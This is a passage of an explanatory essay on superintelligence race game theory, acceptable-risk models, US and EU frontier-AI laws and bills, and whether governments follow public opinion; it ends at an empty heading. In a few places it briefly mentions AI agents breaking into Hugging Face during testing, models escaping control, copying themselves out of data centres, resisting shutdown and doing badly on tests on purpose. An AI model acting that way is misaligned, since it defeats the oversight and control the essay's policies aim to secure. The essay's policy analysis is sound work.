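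Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence fits the second game. They start by assuming, as people who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. If China could steal the technology, America's lead would shrink or vanish, and if it couldn't, it might attack the data centres.

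An AI that could overpower every army would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require progress too fast for rivals to match, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, even in a country that joined the race to defend democracy.

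By Katzke and Futerman's own numbers, cooperation seems to require little trust. On the reading of their payoff table that fits their text, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. It should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

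Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and of concentrated power, either of which would make building less attractive. Still, how much trust a state needs evidently depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is.

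Other papers also argue that racing is against a state's own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and it advises readers not to give much weight to the exact values of the payoffs, as opposed to their order. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

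All of this assumes that states see the danger, but they may well disagree about it. Suppose American leaders value racing alone at 2 and Chinese leaders value it at 4. China will race whatever the United States does, so the Americans do best to race too, even though they would have preferred mutual restraint. The outcome is the same with the countries reversed. A race starts if one government is confident, or if its rival wrongly believes it is. Inspectors could show that China was keeping an agreement today, but not whether its leaders thought they would gain by breaking it next year. Evidence of danger would help more if both governments believed it.

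### Races in which rivals can respond

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second. In a simplified case, suppose that a rival will certainly release its AI and that both players' systems are equally likely to cause a disaster. A player then faces the same risk of disaster whether it goes first or second, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. The result depends on the assumption that nothing the player does would stop the rival.

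*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose their speed of AI development at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum, so a firm's rival might stop. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the maximum speed. Once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The firms can race or pace themselves. If they pace themselves, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research waits for its rival to catch up, and both then advance only as fast as safety research does.

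What happens depends on how the hazard, a measure of the rate at which disaster arrives during a race, compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race and lasting restraint is impossible. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable. Above the higher cutoff, only pacing is stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing half as fast as AI can, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances nine-tenths as fast, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

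The middle range resembles the trust dilemma. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to keep a firm that cares only about profits racing.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that develops a model internally for a long time can build a large lead before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if rivals learn of each other's progress soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge raises the risk, but the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are and cannot respond to later moves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping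 to the agreed pace and can retaliate if it isn't.

*Racing to Ruin* examines a race between two firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster becomes certain, even though they would prefer to stop together. They race to certain disaster in every equilibrium if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who never stops. But faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

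Unlike these firms, real developers do not know how dangerous their technology is, and an optimist among them could spoil the cooperation much as a confident government could.

### How much risk is worth taking

People could agree completely about the danger and still disagree about whether to accept it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. Let g now stand for the yearly growth that AI brings and δ for the yearly chance that it kills everyone. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

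δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. If AI brought 10% growth, society should accept a risk of up to about 1.7% a year.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable and the acceptable risk falls. How quickly it falls depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra money adds less to well-being as income rises. At γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, while at γ = 2 or more, well-being cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however high income goes.

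If AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, Jones finds that a society with γ = 1 should use it for 40 years. That would make people 55 times richer, but with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI at all with either value of γ.

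Jones also considers the case where all of AI's risk comes at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for 10% growth, or for a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
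|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% is easy to check by hand. With γ = 2, an average American life today scores 6 on Jones's numbers, and a life of infinite consumption scores 7. With ordinary growth, the score would average 6.5 over the discounted future. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 7 is more than 6.5, so the risk must be below 0.5/7, or 7.1%. A longer life is different because its value is not capped in the same way. A society might reasonably accept some risk that everyone dies early in return for a lower risk of death every year.

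Profit-seeking companies would accept more danger than the public would. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has stopped keeps developing as long as its profits grow by a higher percentage each year than the yearly risk of disaster. This is Jones's rule with v = 1 instead of 6, because Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of disaster. If profits and consumption both grew by 10% a year, the firm would accept a yearly risk of up to 10%, and the public only 1.7%.

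Competition increases the risk further. In an example with invented parameters, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that a firm whose rival never gets started would stop only after running a 44% chance of disaster, while two evenly matched firms could continue until the chance reached 78%. A law that ended the race by creating a monopoly would still leave a risk that few voters would accept.

But the people who run companies would die too. Jones observes that the rich should be less willing to gamble than the poor, because they gain less from more money. For someone who already consumes a thousand times the American average, his formula with γ = 2 gives a cutoff for acceptable risk below 0.01%, even if the reward is infinite consumption. If AI also halved death rates, the cutoff would rise to about 25%, almost entirely because of the longer life. The desire to consume more is therefore a poor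 explanation for why a billionaire would take such risks. Better explanations are the hope of living longer, the desire for power or fame, and a low estimate of the danger. A developer may also believe that someone less careful will build the technology anyway.

Jones's answers apply if a society can make a single collective decision. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* calls that "a big if", and the race models show why. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, which could be better than building now or giving up. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who care about humanity's future would set lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

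### Facts that would tell the models apart

The most useful evidence would be how developers respond to a binding rule that covers all their rivals. They should welcome the rule if competition alone keeps them from slowing down, and oppose it if they mainly want to protect their profits or are content with the present level of risk. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Such statements don't commit the companies to anything, so their lobbying is better evidence. However, a company that supports a general rule might still oppose a particular bill because it thinks the bill would not bind its rivals.

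The behaviour of a developer with a comfortable lead would help to show whether competition is what makes developers rush. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the leader will take more care as its lead grows and less as it shrinks. A leader that kept neglecting safety without a serious rival would more likely be doing so because it accepts more risk than the public does. To find out, outsiders would need to know how much each company spends on safety and how capable its unreleased models are.

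Similarly, if one country visibly slowed AI development and its rival followed, mistrust would have been the main obstacle. If the rival sped up, the prisoner's dilemma would describe the situation better, although the rival might just doubt that the slowdown was real. Leaders' private estimates of the danger would help show which explanation is right, but people outside their governments are unlikely to see them soon.

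Olson's explanation is the easiest to test in domestic politics. It predicts that a popular measure will have a much better chance of passing once many voters choose candidates based on their positions on it. If AI became a leading election issue and Congress still refused to act, citing China, the race between countries would be the more likely obstacle.

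## Laws and bills that would limit dangerous AI

California and New York have laws that make frontier developers publish their safety plans and report accidents, but neither law gives an official the power to stop a dangerous model. At the other extreme, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose to dissolve any company that builds superintelligence. Legislators have also turned to audits, fines and emergency powers. The table compares the main measures as of the start of December 2026. The thresholds are numbers of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

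| Law or bill | Models covered | Heaviest penalty | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Removal from the EU market | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
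| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Above 10²⁶ operations | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Suspension for imminent risk | In committee in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Defined by capability | Dissolution; 20 years in prison | Pause, ban and destruction | Announced in September 2026 |

### Liability

Ordinary injury law already applies to AI accidents. People harmed by a developer's carelessness can sue for damages, which gives developers a reason to take care. The developer, which knows its own systems best, has to find out which precautions work, so legislators don't have to.

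The incentive weakens once the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, and the developer has $500 billion in assets. If the accident would cause $100 billion of harm, the measure saves the public $500 million on average, and saves the developer the same amount in damages. If it would cause $10 trillion of harm, the measure is worth $50 billion to the public but only $2.5 billion to the developer, which can't pay out more than it has. A developer that cares only about money would then refuse to spend $10 billion on a measure worth five times as much. In general, a developer with assets A that runs a probability p of causing harm H expects to pay

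p × min(H, A)

After an extinction there would be no plaintiffs and no courts.

Compulsory insurance would raise the damages a developer could pay to whatever insurers can cover, which is far less than the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Courts could also make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance by adding damages after small accidents. If a thousand small accidents happened for every $10 trillion catastrophe, adding $10 billion per accident would make developers pay the full expected cost. But nobody knows the real ratio, and the method deters nothing if the catastrophe happens before any small accidents.

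One argument for the criminal penalties in both federal bills in the table is that prison sentences do not depend on a company's assets. But the threat of prison may not deter someone who believes an accident won't happen.

### Disclosure and incident reports

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, makes developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, but the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it later if it publishes a justification.

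California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This is a much lower bar than extinction or permanent loss of control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for most reports. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect in January does not include that ban, so neither law can keep a dangerous model off the market.

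Whether a developer must report an event like the Hugging Face break-in depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury condition and would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company's lawyers could argue that a model it shut down the next day was never out of control.

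Reports could prevent later accidents if regulators or other developers learn from them. They might also help firms trust one another, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts longer when rivals learn of each other's progress. But California and the FRONTIER Act both keep incident reports and quarterly assessments of internal models largely confidential, so rivals would learn little.

Another federal bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government track the use of AI to build better AI, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office presents the bill as a response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Monitoring that development would be a necessary start, but a regulator that saw it speeding up would need another law to intervene.

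### Outside audits

A company that reports on its own safety has a reason to overstate it. Illinois legislators responded with SB 315, which adds independent audits to disclosure. The bill had passed by the time the June draft of a federal law appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against injury claims. This would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but it would have weakened liability, and if a certifier was lax, neither certification nor liability would have protected the public. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. Neither bill is among the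 state frontier laws listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill's audit scheme has two levels:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Audit |
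|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Does the company follow its own framework? |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Is the framework good enough to control catastrophic risk? |

A company that faithfully follows a bad plan would pass the first audit. Only very large developers would need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge the plan itself. The organisation would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the government at least every six months. It would also assess models that the company uses internally and never releases.

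Under the FRONTIER Act, a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test allows any probability of disaster if the promised benefits are large enough. Jones's answers about acceptable risk depended heavily on how much extra money is assumed to add to well-being, and an auditor would have to make the same kind of assumption. In polls, most Americans said that developers should first show that superhuman AI is safe, which is a stricter condition than showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

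A very large developer would have 14 days to tell the organisation how it planned to carry out any recommended corrections. It would then have to submit the organisation's opinion of the plan to the government. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for ignoring these steps. It sets none specifically for carrying out an inadequate plan, although later regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

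The developer chooses and pays the organisation, which gives the organisation a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. But it also makes licensed organisations immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An organisation that was merely careless would therefore owe the victims nothing, though without some immunity few firms might be willing to audit superintelligence.

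The bill's tiers reasonably answer the objection that regulation protects established companies from newcomers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups. Some in the industry still objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

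The tiers create a loophole, because a developer has to exceed both the revenue and the spending limits to qualify for one. A company that raised $20 billion from investors and sold nothing until it had built superintelligence would not count as even a "large" developer. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, but nobody would audit it.

### European supervision

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws, because the European Commission can act against a model as well as demand information about it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test such models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

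The Commission can evaluate models itself and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers that refuse. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. An American developer penalized $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act would owe $365 million after a year, which a company of that size might treat as a business expense.

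The European rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, so a developer can't escape them by moving its laboratory abroad. It would have to give up its European customers, which is expensive. Some companies may still delay products there, leaving Europeans without the benefits.

The Act's reliance on the market is also its main weakness as protection against a loss of control. The Act largely exempts research and development before release, so a company could build a dangerous model in Texas, use it for its own research and never offer it in Europe. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any decision about releasing a product. The Commission could ban such a model from the market afterwards, but that might be too late.

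### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

Unlike the European rules, the FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its release. To do so, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will evade its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or help someone make a weapon. The harm would have to reach the same scale as in SB 53.

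An order would normally proceed in these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. If the Secretary makes a full written finding, a final order follows for 90 days.
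4. The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

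This approach could stop some catastrophes. If an auditor discovered that a model was copying itself out of a data centre, the auditor would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could shut the project down the same day. It would work less well against a danger that builds up slowly or that a model conceals, because development continues unless the government produces clear evidence of the danger. An approval system would instead stop development unless the developer clearly showed that its model was safe.

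The Secretary could also decline to act, and President Trump, who appoints the Secretary, opposes slowing down AI development. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but the government could not use other emergency powers if the procedure proved too slow.

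Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The emergency power partly addresses this objection, since a developer could not lawfully release a suspended model, but the bill would not require anyone to approve a model before its release.

The bill does not cover some outcomes that people reject. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention concentrated power or mass unemployment, and it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A federal government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would therefore fall outside the bill, as long as it kept changing the law to make its actions legal.

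The threshold could also become outdated, because the responsible official may raise it but not lower it. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate). A dangerous capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and a model with that capability would be exempt. The introduced bill also prints the threshold as "10✖26", which could be read as 260, but the sponsors' summary gives the intended number, 10²⁶.

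### Who may set stricter rules

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, has caused the most trouble for the FRONTIER Act. Its forerunner, the Great American AI Act, was a 269-page discussion draft that for three years would have displaced state laws on how developers build AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could have displaced the three state frontier laws, along with others.

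The July bill covered fewer subjects but had no time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate people who use AI. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at existing state laws, despite the word "new."

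The bill would have left a gap between preemption and its own requirements. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would not have had to publish a framework or undergo an audit until a year after the bill became law. The stricter assessments by licensed organisations would have started later still, after 180 days for the rules, some time to license the first organisation, and up to another year before a company had to hire one. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the first assessment might not have begun until the second half of 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected to this gap.

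On 19 November, Trahan announced that she would replace the clause with floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would then override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours.

Many comparisons would be harder. For example, a state might require audits of more companies than the federal law does, but less often. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a law like that was "more protective". The rewrite might need to specify that individual provisions be compared rather than whole laws. Otherwise, courts could spend years on the question.

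The technology industry wants a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

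Its president, Matt Schruers, has a stronger argument about rules that conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that ordinary legal doctrine already resolves direct conflicts in favour of federal law. If state rules differ only in strictness, a company can obey the strictest one everywhere, although this may cost more.

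Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also objected to a three-year preemption clause because, he said, three years is "a lifetime in AI". That objection applies to the June draft and would apply even more strongly to the permanent clause in the July bill.

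In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought Congress could vote on a combined AI package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. She had not yet released its full text. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January must be reintroduced.

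### Testing, pausing and banning

A law could require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Republican Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a step towards this. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) explains that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a compulsory programme to test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent the bill to a committee in September 2025. However, testing does not keep a model off the market unless the law also sets out what happens when a model fails.

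In March 2026, Sanders tried to slow AI development with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would be simple to enforce because inspectors can see a building site more easily than a training run. But developers could keep training in their existing data centres, and more efficient methods would let them do more with the same machines.

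The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency sets rules, according to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The agency would review models, monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the pause or the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the bill as "forthcoming" when Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026.

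A system would count as superintelligence if it matched or exceeded human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The breadth test is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people. It is unclear from the summary which people. If the standard is an average adult, today's chatbots may already be illegal, since they can translate languages, write essays and answer medical questions better than most adults. A system could become extremely dangerous before it met the test if the standard is the best expert in each field.

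A model that is better than any human at mathematics and software but mediocre at everything else would be harder to classify. A defence lawyer could say that two subjects are not a broad range. A prosecutor could reply that the definition also refers to tasks, and that software alone includes thousands of them, from breaking into banks to designing aircraft controls. The prosecutor could also argue that the model is easy to modify, because a superhuman programmer could write and run the code to train itself in other subjects. The only conclusive way to test that claim might be to build the illegal system.

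The takeover test doesn't settle the case either. A model with superhuman software skills might be able to take control of power grids and weapons, or it might fail because it was bad at deceiving people. Nobody could safely find out by letting it try. The words "undermining the U.S. government" could also apply to a much weaker system that was good at writing propaganda.

This is a serious gap, because mathematics and software are the skills most useful for building better AI. A developer could comply with one reading of the law and still create a model that invented superintelligence. The vagueness would also cause problems in a criminal trial. A jury should not have to decide whether mathematics is "broad" when an engineer could go to prison for 20 years, and American courts can strike down a criminal law as unconstitutional if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids.

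A compute threshold would give developers fair notice, but it would cover harmless large models and miss efficient dangerous ones. A list of capability tests would address the danger more directly, but developers could train a model to do badly on them. It might be better for Congress to set the general aim and let the new agency decide about individual models before training continues. If criminal penalties applied only to people who ignored the agency's decision, engineers would know exactly which model was illegal.

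The pause makes the definition of superintelligence less important. If every advanced model needs approval, the agency can refuse the mathematics model because its makers have not shown that they can control it. The agency doesn't have to decide whether the model is superintelligent. The definition would matter mainly for models that the agency could never approve. Congress would still have to define "advanced", but it could set a low compute threshold and let the agency exempt harmless models. So the objection that nobody can define superintelligence is a good reason to rewrite the ban, but a weak reason to reject any system of approval.

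Such an agency would have great power over the industry, and established developers would lobby it. During a pause, they could keep selling their existing models while newcomers waited for permission to build better ones. Basing fees on company size and requiring the agency to publish its reasons for every refusal would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

A ban could also lead to more deaths from disease if superintelligence would have found cures. Narrower systems might find some of those cures, but the breadth test is so wide that it could also outlaw a general research assistant. Supporters of the ban can answer that Congress could repeal it if developers learned to control superintelligence, whereas extinction would be permanent. Deaths during the ban would also be permanent, so the strength of this answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how long the ban would last.

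Developers might also move abroad, or foreign rivals might build what the bill would prohibit Americans from building. The bill would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy, but it cannot make other governments agree. A ban in one country could still delay superintelligence. If American developers were a year ahead of everyone else and stopped, superintelligence would arrive at least a year later, provided that their staff and model weights did not go to a rival.

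## Whether governments follow public opinion

Most Americans want binding rules on AI, and members of Congress from both parties have written bills that would impose them. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Whether that is unusual depends on how often American governments do what most people want.

### Whose opinions predict American policy

The best-known answer is that governments do what the affluent want. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published an analysis of 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US policy. They tested how well support among middle-income Americans, support among people at the 90th income percentile, and the positions of interest groups predicted whether the change happened within four years. Bashir (2015) reanalysed their data and reprints the main result. A larger number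 means that a group's support predicts adoption more strongly.

| Whose support | Considered alone | Considered with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When Gilens and Page included the preferences of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups in the same model, the apparent influence of middle-income citizens almost vanished. Several journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page had not called it one.

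However, middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group politicians are following. The correlation between the two groups' support was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors in the surveys. Bashir generated artificial data with the same overlap, in which middle-income citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent. When he applied Gilens and Page's method to these data, he still found that middle-income citizens had essentially no influence in more than a fifth of his trials. The error disappeared when he reduced the overlap.

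*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used a simpler method, counting how often each group got its way. Majorities of the affluent and of people with middle incomes agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle group 87 times, a difference that chance could explain. The affluent had more success in getting new policies adopted, with 37% of the changes that only they wanted going through, compared with 26% of those that only the middle group wanted.

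In other work, Gilens tried to separate income groups by keeping only the policies on which one group's support exceeded another's by more than ten points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that this method can mislead. The invented numbers below illustrate the problem, assuming each row has the same number of policies.

| Who likes the policies more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
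|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Across all four rows, support among the poor seems irrelevant, because the government adopts 35% of policies whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them. Support among the affluent seems to matter a great deal. But within the top two rows, and within the bottom two, adoption rises with support among the poor. Politicians may listen only to the affluent, or they may listen to everyone while something else, such as business lobbying, helps the policies in the top two rows. The numbers fit both explanations equally well.

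Enns concludes that Gilens's data cannot be used to separate the influence of different income groups, and instead compares the public as a whole with organised interests. Both predicted policy, with coefficients of 3.11 for public opinion and 2.37 for business groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier exchange, Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where the middle class wants it even when the affluent disagree. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that it isn't enough for people to get what they want by coincidence.

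That objection matters for AI, because the coincidence would end if the owners of AI companies wanted something most people reject. None of this research measures the owners' influence. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,000 in 2022, and Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might make that much. He thinks the super-rich probably do have undue influence, but the data don't cover them.

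In the same data, according to Bashir, changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened 47% of the time, and those favoured by at least 80% of the affluent happened 52% of the time. This suggests that even if four-fifths of voters really want a law on AI, it would be quite ordinary for the law not to pass within four years.

### Quiet and noisy politics

The main finding of political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a book about corporate takeovers and executive pay, is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence business has over the rules (last chapter, "Business Power and Democratic Politics"). Culpepper attributes managers' success to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

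Legislators rely on companies' expertise when an issue gets little public attention, but they have to worry about voters once newspapers and television cover it. The public can pay attention to only a few issues at a time, so the people most affected by a rule usually keep control of it. Mark A. Smith similarly found, in a study described in the journal American Affairs, that the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, tended to lose unless the public was on its side. The study covered more than two thousand issues on which the Chamber took a position.

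In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper adds that divisions within business weaken it. After the financial crisis, once British banks saw that the government would impose structural reforms, each fought for its own exemptions instead of a common position. But business can still win when the public is paying attention. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business associations united against it, persuaded the press that the tax would kill small companies, and helped defeat it.

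If Culpepper is right, AI developers should get most of what they want while few voters are paying attention, and less as attention grows. They should lose first when they need Congress to pass something, because blocking a law in the United States is much easier than passing one. A divided industry should do worse than a united one. The subject of the attention also matters, because politicians who hear complaints about data centres can satisfy them with rules on electricity bills, without addressing loss of control.

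### The record from 2024 to 2026

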